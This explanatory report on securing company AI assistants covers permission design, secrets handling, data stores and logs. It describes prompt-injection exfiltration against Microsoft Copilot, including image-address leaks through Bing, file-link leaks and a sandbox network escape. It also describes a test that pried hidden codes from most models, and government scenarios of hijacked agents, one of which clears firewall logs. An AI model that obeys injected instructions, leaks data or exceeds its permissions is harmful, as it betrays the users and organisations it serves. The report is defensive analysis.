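That attack was *SearchLeak*, which the security company Varonis published in June 2026. It used a link that opened Copilot's company-wide search with an instruction already filled in, and one click ran the instruction. Copilot could then search everything the victim had access to, including email, calendar entries and files, and write the result into an image address. Microsoft wrapped Copilot's answer so that the browser would display any code as plain text, but it did this only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the protection took effect. The request went to Bing's image search, which then contacted the attacker's address from Microsoft's own servers, where the browser's list of permitted servers did not apply.

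Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, but its numerical score has varied. The 4 June record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) gives a score of 6.5 out of 10 and lists user action as required. A later copy of the advisory, STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), gives 7.5 and lists no user action as required, although the attack Varonis demonstrated needs the user to click. Both list an official fix.

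CoSnitch, another Varonis discovery, affected the general-purpose Copilot on Microsoft's public website. It also started with a link that ran an instruction. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* explains that the attacker could at first take only what the victim had told Copilot, but could also take data from Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar if the victim had connected them. A web page could also plant instructions in Copilot's saved memory when a user asked for a summary. According to the United Nations University, these instructions remained after users changed their password or moved to a new device, and users could reliably remove them only by reviewing and resetting the memory themselves.

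Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026), published on 3 December, describes three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot from the EchoLeak team, which by then belonged to Cato Networks. All three began with an unread email and an ordinary question to Copilot, and the victim did not have to approve any permissions (Nexo Causal, 2026, *ReLeak*). They differed in how the data left (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). One used an image address that Bing fetched. Another had Copilot save an Office document or PDF with the data embedded in a link, and the data left the company when Microsoft's background software processed the file. In the third, Copilot sent the data directly to an outside server by running Python code in its sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no network access.

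| Attack | Entry | Exit | User action needed | Fixed | Evidence of real-world use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email from any sender | Image address, passed on by a Teams service | An ordinary question to Copilot | By 11 June 2025 | None; Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected |
| SearchLeak | Link with an instruction filled in | Image address, passed on by Bing | One click | By 4 June 2026 | None; Microsoft's advisory lists it as not exploited |
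| CoSnitch | Link that runs an instruction; web page that plants one in memory | Data sent to the attacker's server | One click; for the memory attack, asking for a summary of the page | 18 August 2026 | Varonis found none |
| ReLeak, images | Email from an outsider | Image address, passed on by Bing | An ordinary question to Copilot | 15 November 2026 | Cato knows of none |
| ReLeak, files | Email from an outsider | Link in a saved file, opened by background software | An ordinary question to Copilot | 11 November 2026 | Cato knows of none |
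| ReLeak, code | Email from an outsider | Python code that contacted an outside server | An ordinary question to Copilot | 17 September 2026 | Cato knows of none |

### What the repeated patches show

Microsoft's fix for SearchLeak closed one route through Bing but left another open. Cato reported its image attack between 29 July and 20 August 2026, weeks after that fix, and the data again left through an image address that Bing fetched. SearchLeak resembled Reprompt, an earlier one-click attack on the personal version of Copilot that Microsoft had patched in January, according to The Next Web. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that Reprompt kept taking data even after the victim closed the chat.

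Faisal points out that new features for displaying images, writing files and running code each gave data another way to leave. Attackers also have more ways in. Lahav showed in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) that a malicious document could give an attacker a live, two-way connection to a victim's Copilot session.

All three of Willison's conditions remain because customers want the functions that create them. Companies buy Copilot to answer questions from private files and incoming mail, and to produce documents and messages that people will use. Microsoft can make each function safer, but removing any of them would make the product less useful. Cato's researchers said that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak.

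A defender of Copilot could reply that this record shows security research working as intended. Researchers reported the flaws privately, and Microsoft fixed them. It fixed CoSnitch and ReLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Cato knows of no exploitation of ReLeak, and the other attacks have no reported victims. For a less publicised Copilot vulnerability that Microsoft disclosed in March 2026, GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) records an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, of "Exploitation: none". The long list of flaws may also mean that many researchers are looking for them.

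The attacks show that theft was possible, but not how often it happens. Microsoft runs the service and can search its own logs, so its statement that EchoLeak affected no customers is fairly strong evidence. Statements about exploitation from Cato and Varonis are weaker evidence, because the two companies cannot see most customers' traffic and would probably not know about a careful attacker. The attacks were also hard for a victim to notice. An attacker using EchoLeak could keep the email that carried the attack out of the cited sources, and SearchLeak used a link to a Microsoft address and sent the data out through Bing.

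Microsoft took months to fix some of the flaws after learning of them. EchoLeak and Reprompt each took roughly five months, and CoSnitch took eight. Microsoft fixed ReLeak's code attack within about seven weeks, while the other two took roughly three months or more. Ravia believes that no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak. A company that rents its assistant may therefore have to either accept the exposure until the vendor fixes the flaw or disconnect a data source, such as the mailbox.

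### Controls on output

Controls on output start from the assumption that an injection will sometimes succeed, and try to stop the result from leaving or running.

Encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning for the receiving program, so that a browser displays code as text instead of running it. SearchLeak shows that timing matters, and Varonis recommends cleaning the output at the moment of display. For an answer that appears word by word, this means cleaning every fragment before the browser receives it. Encoding also has to suit the destination, because text that is safe on a web page may still work as a formula in a spreadsheet or a command in a terminal. Encoding does not help if the wrong person reads a plain-text answer.

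A more direct measure is to block automatic fetches. If the staff assistant's chat page never loads images from outside addresses, a hostile email can't use a picture to send data without a click. An assistant that mostly answers questions about contracts and leave loses little without these images. Developers sometimes have their own server fetch the images instead, which hides the employee's browser from the outside site, but that server can then send the data to the attacker, as Bing did in SearchLeak. The block also has to cover programs other than the chat page. In ReLeak's file attack, background software made the request, so blocking images in the browser would not have helped. Employees could still send data by clicking a link, so the application can either remove links or show the full address before an employee follows one.

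Allow-lists let the application contact only approved destinations. Copilot's list of image servers had about thirty entries, several of which covered every address under a domain. Such a list checks only the first server that receives the request, and both Teams and Bing could forward it to another server. Varonis therefore advises companies to review every approved domain for services that fetch addresses supplied by users. Shared hosting is another weakness, because approving all of SharePoint also approves sites that an attacker has set up there. The EchoLeak team found a way to send data out through such a site, although it required the victim to accept an invitation. A short list of exact addresses is safer than a list of trusted companies, but somebody has to update it whenever a supplier moves a file.

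For tools and code, the company can apply the same rule to the network. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking all outgoing connections by default and opening only those the application needs, which can work even after an attacker has taken control of the model's output. They also recommend rejecting redirects and addresses inside the company's own network. However, a network block can fail if it is badly implemented. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that Microsoft had documented the block on its Python sandbox, but the block failed. A company can test its own block by trying to connect out from inside the sandbox, and should repeat the test after each update.

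Ready-made output checkers cover only part of the problem. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reviewed Guardrails AI, a collection of checks that developers can add to an application, and found that most did not directly apply to their attacks; the exception was a check on database queries. Monitoring can help detect leaks through known routes, but an alert usually comes after the data has gone. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* suggests watching for unusual Copilot search links and abnormal connections to Bing's image service.

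Email is the hardest channel to control in the running example, because the assistant is supposed to write to outsiders. An allow-list of customers' addresses would not stop the buyer who planted the instruction, since his address is on it. The application has to check whether the content is appropriate for the recipient, for example by holding any email to one customer that contains text from another customer's contract. This check catches copied clauses but can miss a paraphrase or a single discount figure. For messages that draw on contracts or HR records, the account manager should see the recipient and the full text before the application sends them.

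## Whose permissions the model uses

When the staff assistant looks up a salary, the HR system receives a query from an account, not the employee's question, and returns whatever that account is allowed to read. The company therefore has to decide which account the assistant uses.

### One powerful account, or each employee's own rights

In the simpler design, an administrator creates a service account, a login for the assistant itself, in each of the three systems. Because the assistant serves every employee, these accounts need access to everything any employee might ask about, which means all 2,000 personnel records, every contract and every mailbox. The application checks the employee's login at the chat page, then queries the HR system using the service account.

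In the other design, the assistant uses delegated rights. When an employee signs in, the company's login service gives the application a token, a piece of data proving that the application is acting for that employee, for a limited time and for listed purposes. Many companies use a standard called OAuth for this. The application sends the token with every query, and the HR system applies the same rules as if the employee had opened the HR page.

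Suppose an employee asks the model what a colleague earns. If the application queries the HR system through a service account, the system returns the figure, and only a check in the application can reliably withhold it. If the developers wrote no check, the only protection is an instruction in the system prompt, which the model might not follow. With delegated rights, the application queries the HR system using the employee's own permissions, and the system denies the request. The salary never enters the context window, so the employee cannot get it out of the model, however the question is worded.

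If the assistant uses the service account, the instructions that the buyer hid in his email to the account manager can make it retrieve HR records that she cannot open. With delegated rights, the assistant can reach only her contracts, her mailbox and her own personnel record. The loss is then much smaller, but it still includes the other customers' discounts that the buyer was after.

| | Service account | Delegated rights |
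|---|---|---|
| An employee asks for a colleague's salary | The HR system returns it | The HR system refuses |
| An outsider's instructions reach the account manager's context window | All personnel records, contracts and mailboxes are exposed | Her contracts, mailbox and own personnel record are exposed |
| An outsider's instructions reach an HR officer's context window | All personnel records, contracts and mailboxes are exposed | All personnel records and the officer's mailbox are exposed |
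| Name in the HR system's log | The assistant's | The employee's |
| Overnight work with nobody signed in | Possible | Needs a separate account |

Delegation helps least when the person asking has wide access. If only the 20 HR staff among the 2,000 employees can see the full salary list, delegation stops an attacker from getting it through the other 99%. But the attacker can still email the HR staff, who routinely receive messages from strangers applying for jobs.

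*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes two previously reported cases that show the same limit. In 2024, a message planted in a public channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, made Slack's assistant leak data from a victim's private channels. In 2025, a bug report planted on GitHub, a site where developers store code, led a developer's assistant to publish data from the developer's private projects. In both cases, the victim had permission to read all the leaked data.

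Delegated rights also take more work. Older systems may not accept tokens, and the program that fills the vector store overnight has no employee to act for. It usually runs under a service account, so the search has to check permissions again before it returns a passage. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) still prefer per-user access over shared administrator tokens. They also recommend separate identities for reading and writing, so that an assistant answering a question about a contract cannot change the contract.

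### The confused deputy

The service account has the same flaw that Norm Hardy described in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy had worked at Tymshare, which rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into executable code. The operating system let the compiler write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. That directory also held the company's billing file.

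A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. He had no permission to write to it, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, allowed the write, and the company lost its billing data.

Every component had followed its rules. The compiler held permissions from two sources, the company's for keeping statistics and the customer's for producing his output, and it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. In Hardy's remedy, the customer passes the permission along with the file name. A customer who could not write to the billing file would then have had no permission to pass. Delegated rights apply the same idea to the assistant by passing the employee's permission along with the request.

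The remedy requires the program to identify whose request it is carrying out, which a language model may fail to do. When the buyer's instructions are in the context window, the model may propose a search that serves the buyer. The application attaches the account manager's token because she is signed in, and the contract system receives a valid request from a valid user. This is why David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but can only reduce how often a model is confused and how much damage follows.

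He therefore asks designers to assume that an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. He also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that had just read the buyer's email could then open only the buyer's own contract. The rule would have prevented the theft of the discounts, but it would also prevent the account manager from using the assistant to compare the buyer's proposal with what other customers pay.

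### Permissions wider than the task

An agent's influence can also grow after launch. In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, an attacker takes over a minor tool and goes on to approve payments. The agencies class this as a confused deputy and trace it to two ordinary decisions. The organisation gave its procurement agent broad access to reduce friction, and it reviewed the agent's permissions only at first deployment. Other agents later began to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions, so its influence grew although nobody had granted it new permissions.

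In a second scenario, which involves no hidden text, an organisation lets an agent write anywhere on its computers so that it can install security updates. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow both. In a third scenario, a customer-support agent checks permissions once at start-up and reuses the result. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can then call account-management functions that should require a new check each time.

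The agencies invented these scenarios to explain how such failures happen, so they don't show how often they occur. They recommend that each agent have its own identity and keys, and that the organisation check permission at every call. No agent should be able to change its own privileges, and any rights it passes to another agent should expire. A calendar assistant should see only the meetings of the person asking, and an email assistant should be limited in which inboxes it can write to.

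For the renewal question, the staff assistant needs to read one customer's contract and send one message to one address. It could have those permissions for a few minutes, with the HR connector closed throughout. The agencies go further, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out connecting HR records to an assistant that can send email. A company that finds this too strict can still follow part of the advice by not connecting HR records.

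### Files that too many people could always read

A model that uses delegated rights inherits any errors in the existing permissions. In most companies, some files are open to far more people than anyone intended, a problem called oversharing. For example, a manager shares a salary spreadsheet with "anyone in the company" because that is quicker than listing six names, or saves it in a project folder whose membership has grown for years.

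Before the assistant was added, a confidential file that too many employees could open did little harm, because an employee had to know it existed or happen to search for the right keyword. Searching by meaning removes that obstacle. If an employee asks what team leaders earn, the assistant can find a spreadsheet with an uninformative name because its contents are close to the question. The employee may not have been looking for a confidential file. Nobody has broken a rule, and the log records the access as permitted.

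Most published figures on oversharing come from companies that sell software for finding overshared files. These companies measure their own customers and usually count the files that staff could open, not how often an assistant shows one to the wrong person. A company learns more from its own trial before launch, in which someone signs in with an ordinary employee's account and asks the assistant about salaries, redundancies, disciplinary cases and planned acquisitions.

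Repairing the permissions is slow, because each file needs an owner who knows who should have access, and restricting a folder may interrupt somebody's work. In the meantime, the company can exclude whole sites from the assistant's search, starting with those nobody has reviewed, and make new company-wide links expire. The repair is worth doing even if the company drops the assistant, since an intruder with one stolen login can search the same files.

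### Queries that the model writes

Some assistants replace fixed queries, such as those behind an HR page, with queries that the model writes, so that people can ask questions nobody foresaw. If an employee asks how her pay compares with her team's, the model may write a query that retrieves everyone's salary. Making the database account read-only does not prevent this, because the query only reads data.

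The developers could tell the model to add a condition restricting each query to the employee's own record, but the model may omit it by mistake or because of an instruction in a document. Using code to inspect each query before it runs is better, but a query can reach the same salary through a join, a nested query or a stored view, and the code has to recognise them all.

Row-level security moves the rule into the database. An administrator attaches a condition to the salary table, for example that the employee number in a row must match the current user's. The database adds this condition to every query on the table, however the model wrote it. A request for all salaries then returns only the current user's row.

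This works only if the developers also get several details right:

- **Identity.** The employee number must come from the login, through code that the model's query cannot override. Some designs keep it in a session setting, and a query able to change that setting could impersonate anyone.
- **Account.** The assistant must not connect as an administrator or as the owner of the table. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, exempts table owners from row rules by default.
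- **Columns.** Employees may need a colleague's phone number from a table that also holds salaries. A row rule shows the whole row or none of it, so the database also needs permissions on columns.

Row rules can also produce wrong answers without warning. If an employee asks for the company's average salary, the database averages the only row she may see, and the assistant may report her own pay as the average. For HR data, a small set of fixed queries is usually better. The model picks one, such as the holiday balance, and the application fills in the employee number. Employees can ask only what those queries cover, but the company keeps the protection it had before.

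### Secrets in the prompt

To use an outside service, a program normally needs a key, a string of characters that works like a password. Developers sometimes put keys in the system prompt or in a tool's description because that is the quickest way to get a call working, and employees paste them into the chat. Kenney and colleagues describe how one pasted key can end up in the conversation history, logs, saved memory, vector store, generated code and error messages. Anyone who reads one of these copies can use the key from anywhere, without going through the assistant.

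An attacker can also simply ask the model for confidential information. In November 2026, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues reported testing 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. They put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt and told the model never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to persuade each model to reveal the code, and succeeded with 296 of them (82%). The researchers had discarded 17 of the remaining models and had not finished testing the other 50, so the study does not show that any model is safe. Including four newer models, the agent succeeded with 300, and in 170 of these cases it switched from English to another language, most often French.

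Each success shows only that a model revealed the code at least once to an attacker who could keep trying. The catalogue includes many cheap and specialised models, such as those for role-play, that few companies would choose for HR work. The code was also a meaningless string, and a model might handle something labelled as a database password differently. However, the instruction to protect the code was about as broad as the one that cut leaks to zero in Rahman and Kim's experiment, and it still failed against an attacker who could adapt.

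A system prompt can be worth stealing even if it contains no keys. It may name internal systems, describe the tools, or state the amount below which a refund needs no approval, all of which helps an attacker plan. Public collections already hold the system prompts of more than 30 AI products. Developers should write the system prompt as if customers will read it, and enforce any important limit in code.

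### Calls without showing the model the key

The model can make a call without the key. Kenney and colleagues describe a vault, a separate component that stores keys. The model specifies a connector, such as "contract system", and the vault attaches the key and sends the request to the address registered for that connector. Neither the model nor any code it writes holds the key, so an injection cannot make the model reveal it.

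In September 2026 the researchers tested a working product, Corvic Security Vault, from inside the isolated environment where the agent's code runs. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded, although the code making it contained no key. The researchers then searched the environment's settings and files for the key and didn't find it. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive and to two unrelated services, and none of the five received the key. All 16 checks gave the expected result.

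The researchers work for Corvic, which sells the product, and they chose the 16 checks themselves, so the work is more a demonstration than a trial. They did not test redirects, where an approved server passes a request on to another address. Redirects are worth testing because an approved server forwarded the data in both EchoLeak and SearchLeak. The paper does report that a connector to an economic data service failed because the vault put the key in a part of the request where that service does not look for it, though nothing leaked.

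A vault does little about excessive permissions. On the researchers' risk scale, which runs up to 25, it lowered the score for a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for an over-privileged connector only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements, but the reasoning is sound. If the key can delete contracts, a hijacked model can send a deletion request through the vault, which will attach the key as usual. A vault also collects keys in one place. In June 2024, Hugging Face told users that it had detected unauthorised access to the secrets they stored with its hosted applications, and advised them to replace their keys.

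### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026), but North Korea denies it (The Korea Herald, *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft*, 2026). One step of the attack went through an AI tool that Binance ran for its staff.

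Binance published its findings on 3 November. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives the sequence:

1. In June, an engineer on the wallet team clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' roles.
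2. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a test assignment onto his work computer. It contained malware that his security software missed.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer to reach the internal AI tool, and through it they compromised the computers of the first engineer and a third. On the first engineer's machine they found a token that allowed him to deploy new programs on Binance's systems.
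4. On 29 October, working from the third engineer's computer, they used the stolen token to deploy a program that emptied the wallets. Five wallets sent out 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes.

Some coverage gives AI a larger role than these events support. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, refers to the first engineer, who had wanted to install an AI coding tool. But the malware came with the fake copy of Homebrew, and Binance replaced that computer. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, writes that the attackers used the internal tool to take control of the wallets. According to Binance, they used the tool to get onto two computers, then reached the wallets nine days later with a stolen token.

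Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes a middle view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He considers the victim's own AI tool the only new element. The rest was a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and he says "none of it required a model". Segal sells software that watches for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has no obvious commercial reason to stress the AI tool.

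The tool mattered because it linked an ordinary engineer's computer to two that led to the wallets. The attackers may not have needed it, since they were patient and had infected the first engineer's computer once before without it. The press accounts do not explain how the tool gave them control of the other machines. The attackers may have used prompt injection, or sent the tool commands under the second engineer's login.

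In late November, Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said that overly broad access rights granted when the company introduced its internal AI tools may have contributed to a $6.3 billion hack, though Binance had not established the final technical cause. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), which relies on Yahoo Finance, reported the remark. Her statement is more believable because it is damaging to her own company, and it is consistent with Binance's decision to rebuild the tool and its access controls.

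If excessive access was the cause, limiting the tool to the second engineer's own rights might have confined the attackers to what he could access. A vault would have kept the deployment token off the first engineer's computer, but whoever controlled that computer could still have used the vault to deploy a program. Requiring a second person to approve each deployment to the wallet systems would have made the money harder to steal, however the attackers got in.

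## The stores of sensitive data that integration creates

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies warned that agentic systems often hold users' prompts, an organisation's documents in a RAG store, and API keys for outside services. They wrote that bringing all this together makes such systems "an attractive target for malicious actors".

An attacker can steal these copies without tricking the model or using an employee's access rights. The HR system can block anyone outside HR from seeing a salary, but its rules do not apply to a copy in a log file.

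OWASP (2026) published a catalogue of 21 data risks in March, separate from its Top 10. According to OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative*, the catalogue follows data as it moves through a system and does not rank the risks. Each entry describes an attack, what the attacker needs, the impact, and countermeasures at three levels of difficulty. OWASP numbers the risks in a single list, and the groups below were added to make it easier to read.

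| Type of failure | OWASP's entries |
|---|---|
| Data reaches the wrong person | Sensitive data leakage (1); leakage through images, audio and other channels (9); bleed between users' conversations (11); inference and reconstruction (18) |
| Copies are hard to track or protect | Governance, lifecycle and classification (7); synthetic data and anonymisation (10); vector store platforms (13); excessive telemetry and monitoring (14); over-broad context windows (15); availability and resilience (17) |
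| People, tools or agents have too much access | Agent identity and credentials (2); "shadow AI", which staff use without approval (3); data exchange with tools and other agents (6); unsafe database queries in natural language (12); browser and desktop assistants (16); people who label data (19) |
| Someone tampers with data | Poisoning of data and models (4); integrity and validation (5); disinformation through poisoned data (21) |
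| The company breaks the law or loses its model | Non-compliance (8); theft or replication of the model (20) |

### Seven places for one letter

Suppose an HR officer asks the assistant to summarise a written warning to an employee. The HR system deletes the warning after a year, but by then the assistant may have copied all or part of it into seven other kinds of store, all under the company's control. The table shows typical arrangements, though products differ.

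| Store | What enters | Who can read it | How long it stays | Does deleting the original delete the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search index and vector store | Passages from every connected source, with their embeddings | Administrators; employees, through the assistant | Until someone rebuilds the index, or longer | Only if the indexing program checks for deletions |
| Conversation logs | Requests and answers | The employee, administrators, support staff and often developers | Months or years, unless someone sets a limit | No |
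| Long-term memory | Notes about people, customers and tasks | The employee concerned, or everyone if the memory is shared | Until the note expires or someone deletes it | No |
| Caches | Recent answers and search results | The application; other employees, if the cache ignores who is asking | Minutes to days | Not until the entry expires, unless the application clears it |
| Monitoring traces | Whole context windows, tool calls, error messages | Developers, operations and security staff | Days to months | No |
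| Test sets | Real requests and documents, with the expected answers | Developers, testers and any contractors who grade answers | As long as the tests are useful, often years | No |
| Fine-tuning data | Examples of requests and good answers | Developers; users may draw some of it out of the trained model | As long as the model is in use | No; the company also has to retrain the model |

The search index receives the letter even if nobody asks about it, because the indexing program copies every document it can reach. The program then checks on a schedule for new or changed files. Unless the developers also make it check for missing ones, the assistant can still find the letter after HR has deleted it. SecureFlag's *Understanding GenAI Data Security Risks* (2026), a summary of OWASP's guide by a security-training company, describes the same problem with customer records, where the company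 deletes the record but the embedding remains because nobody reported it for erasure. The index's copy of the permissions can also become outdated. If HR restricts a folder on Monday and the index doesn't copy the new access list until Sunday, people who lost access can still read the folder through the assistant for most of a week.

An index can also outlast the assistant that used it. Embeddings from two different programs are generally not comparable, so a company that changes its embedding program has to build a new index, and the old one may stay on a server and in its backups. The *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre wrote for public bodies, advises securing systems near the end of their life as rigorously as live ones. Even a live index may be less protected than the databases it copies, because vector stores may lack the controls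 that companies expect of their main systems, as *Information Leaked to Vector Store* from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, warns. Researchers have recovered much of the original text from embeddings, so keeping only the embeddings would not solve this.

The assistant's long-term memory may hold a note that the employee is on a final warning. If he appeals and wins, HR can correct its own record, but the note stays as it was and can influence later answers about him.

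A cache saves answers so that the application doesn't have to produce them again. If the application looks them up only by the wording of the question, a colleague who asks the same question as the HR officer may receive her answer. Developers can prevent this by including the employee's identity or access rights in the lookup.

Monitoring traces record what the model received and did at each step, so developers can find out why it chose the wrong tool. They often contain far more than the conversation log, including retrieved passages that never appeared in the answer. SecureFlag notes that logging systems often have weaker access controls than the application they monitor. It also describes a real incident from OWASP's guide, in which engineers turned on debug mode to investigate an unstable agent and the resulting records contained login tokens, system prompts and customer data.

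Developers like to test a new model on requests that the old one handled poorly, so they save real examples. The HR officer's request is a tempting choice because it involves dates, company policy and judgement. Once it is in a test set, developers may copy it to laptops and send it to contractors who grade the answers. The expiry date set for the letter in the HR system does not apply to these copies.

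Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on the company's own examples. The company then has to protect both the file of examples and the model, which may have memorised some of them. SecureFlag points out that removing the source data does not remove what a model has memorised. A model also has no access rules for individual facts, so a company that fine-tunes on HR records can't reliably keep those records from sales staff who use the model.

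### Why conversation logs are unusually sensitive

The HR system's log might record that an officer opened personnel file 1043 at 09:12. The assistant's log contains her question in plain language, with her name and the time. She might ask whether two late arrivals after a written warning justify dismissal, and whether the company can act before the employee's parental leave begins. No document in the three original systems states that intention.

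People give an assistant sensitive background because it improves the answer. An employee who asks how much notice she has to give may add that she has an offer from a competitor. Another may describe a manager's behaviour and ask whether it counts as harassment. Administrators or support staff with access to the logs can then read things that employees may not have told HR. The answers are sensitive too, because one answer can combine a salary with details from a contract that the people who normally see the salary have no right to open.

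A consumer app, Chat & Ask AI, shows how much such a log can contain. A security researcher found its database open, and 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Each user's file contained their complete, timestamped chat history. Some users had asked about suicide. Employees would probably tell a staff assistant less, but their names and job titles would be attached to what they wrote.

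The six agencies warn about aggregation, but in the same guidance they recommend monitoring user prompts, tool calls, memory interactions, internal reasoning and decisions, and keeping comprehensive logs. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs, which is sensible given their scenario in which an insider has an agent clear the firewall's records. Following these recommendations creates a large store of data that is deliberately hard to erase.

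Elastic's *Guide to the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* describes a monitoring design that gathers logs, metrics, traces and security events into a single data store. This helps an analyst connect a strange email with a tool call made a minute later, but it also exposes all of that data to anyone who breaks into the monitoring system.

The agencies acknowledge that agent logs are often repetitive and contain data "superfluous to effective oversight". A company may therefore be able to keep less log data without weakening its investigations. Until it has decided what to drop, it should at least restrict access to the logs as tightly as access to the most sensitive system that feeds them, here the HR system.

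### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. A company has ten separate stores. Each has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, and a breach of any one store costs £1m. The expected yearly loss is the chance multiplied by the cost, added up over the stores:

10 × 0.01 × £1m = £100,000

Now the company moves everything into one store with the same 1% chance. A breach exposes all the data and costs £10m:

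0.01 × £10m = £100,000

The average loss is the same, but the single store's losses are rarer and larger. If breaches are independent, the ten stores have a 9.6% chance of at least one breach in a year and a 63% chance over ten years. The single store has only a 9.6% chance over ten years, but a breach costs ten times as much. A company that could pay for several £1m breaches over a decade might not survive a £10m one.

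The assistant searches an AI index of copied data, while the originals normally remain in the HR system, the mail server and the contract repository. If the index contains everything, it adds about £100,000 of expected loss to the company's original £100,000.

The result changes again if a richer store attracts more attackers. If they raise the index's yearly chance of a breach from 1% to 3%, the index alone adds £300,000. Linked data may also be worth more than the separate sources, for instance because a thief can match names in one to salaries in another. If that raises the cost of a breach to £15m, the index adds £150,000 at a 1% chance and £450,000 at 3%.

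| Arrangement | Expected yearly loss | Worst single breach |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate stores (1%, £1m each) | £100,000 | £1m |
| One store in place of the ten (1%, £10m) | £100,000 | £10m |
| The ten stores plus an index (1%, £10m) | £200,000 | £10m |
| The same, if the index attracts attackers (3%, £10m) | £400,000 | £10m |
| The same, if linked data is worth more (1%, £15m) | £250,000 | £15m |
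| The same, with both effects (3%, £15m) | £550,000 | £15m |
| Ten neglected stores (3%, £1m each) | £300,000 | £1m |
| One well-defended store in place of the neglected ten (0.5%, £10m) | £50,000 | £10m |
| The ten neglected stores plus a well-defended index (0.5%, £10m) | £350,000 | £10m |

The last three rows show a good case for combining stores. Ten departments may each run an old server with forgotten logins and nobody to install updates. A single store with a full-time security team can be much safer than the ten servers combined, even though its worst breach is larger. That breach may also cost less than £10m, because the company pays for one investigation and one set of lawyers.

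But the reduction in risk comes from closing the neglected stores. A well-defended index added alongside them still increases the total risk. The argument therefore supports an AI project only if the company uses it to retire or repair old systems. That work is slow, and a hurried project team may skip it.

The calculation also assumes that the ten stores would be breached separately. If one administrator's password opens all of them, or if the assistant uses a service account with broad access in each, a single theft can expose everything, so the worst breach costs £10m even without an index.

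The least certain factor is how much a store's value attracts attackers. The six agencies assert this effect but do not measure it. An attacker who needs few resources to search for weaknesses has less reason to ignore small stores, which could weaken the effect. A valuable store could still be worth a longer and more determined attempt.

### Exposed stores in 2025 and 2026

The closest real case to the staff assistant is Lilli, an internal assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey launched in 2023. Employees use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and discuss client work. On 28 February 2026 an AI agent from the security company CodeWall reached Lilli's production database without a login. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* lists 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 57,000 user accounts and records of 728,000 files. The agent also found 3.68 million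 passages from the RAG store and could read individual employees' search histories. DHInsights considers the histories a deeper exposure than an ordinary database breach because they showed what particular consultants were researching.

The cause was SQL injection, made worse by missing login checks. Of more than 200 API endpoints, 22 did not require a login. One of the 22, which saved users' searches, used parameterised queries for the values but put field names directly into the SQL command. McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints on 2 March, the day after CodeWall reported them. Lilli had been in production for more than two years, and CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw during that time.

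McKinsey disputes how much this mattered. It told The Stack that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else had accessed client data. According to ig.technology, McKinsey also said that the underlying files were stored separately and were never at risk. CodeWall says it read only what it needed to confirm each flaw, so its large numbers describe what the agent could reach, not what it took. The company sells this kind of testing and benefits from an alarming total. But Price says McKinsey's team read and amended the account before publication, and McKinsey did not deny in its statement that the staff's messages could be reached.

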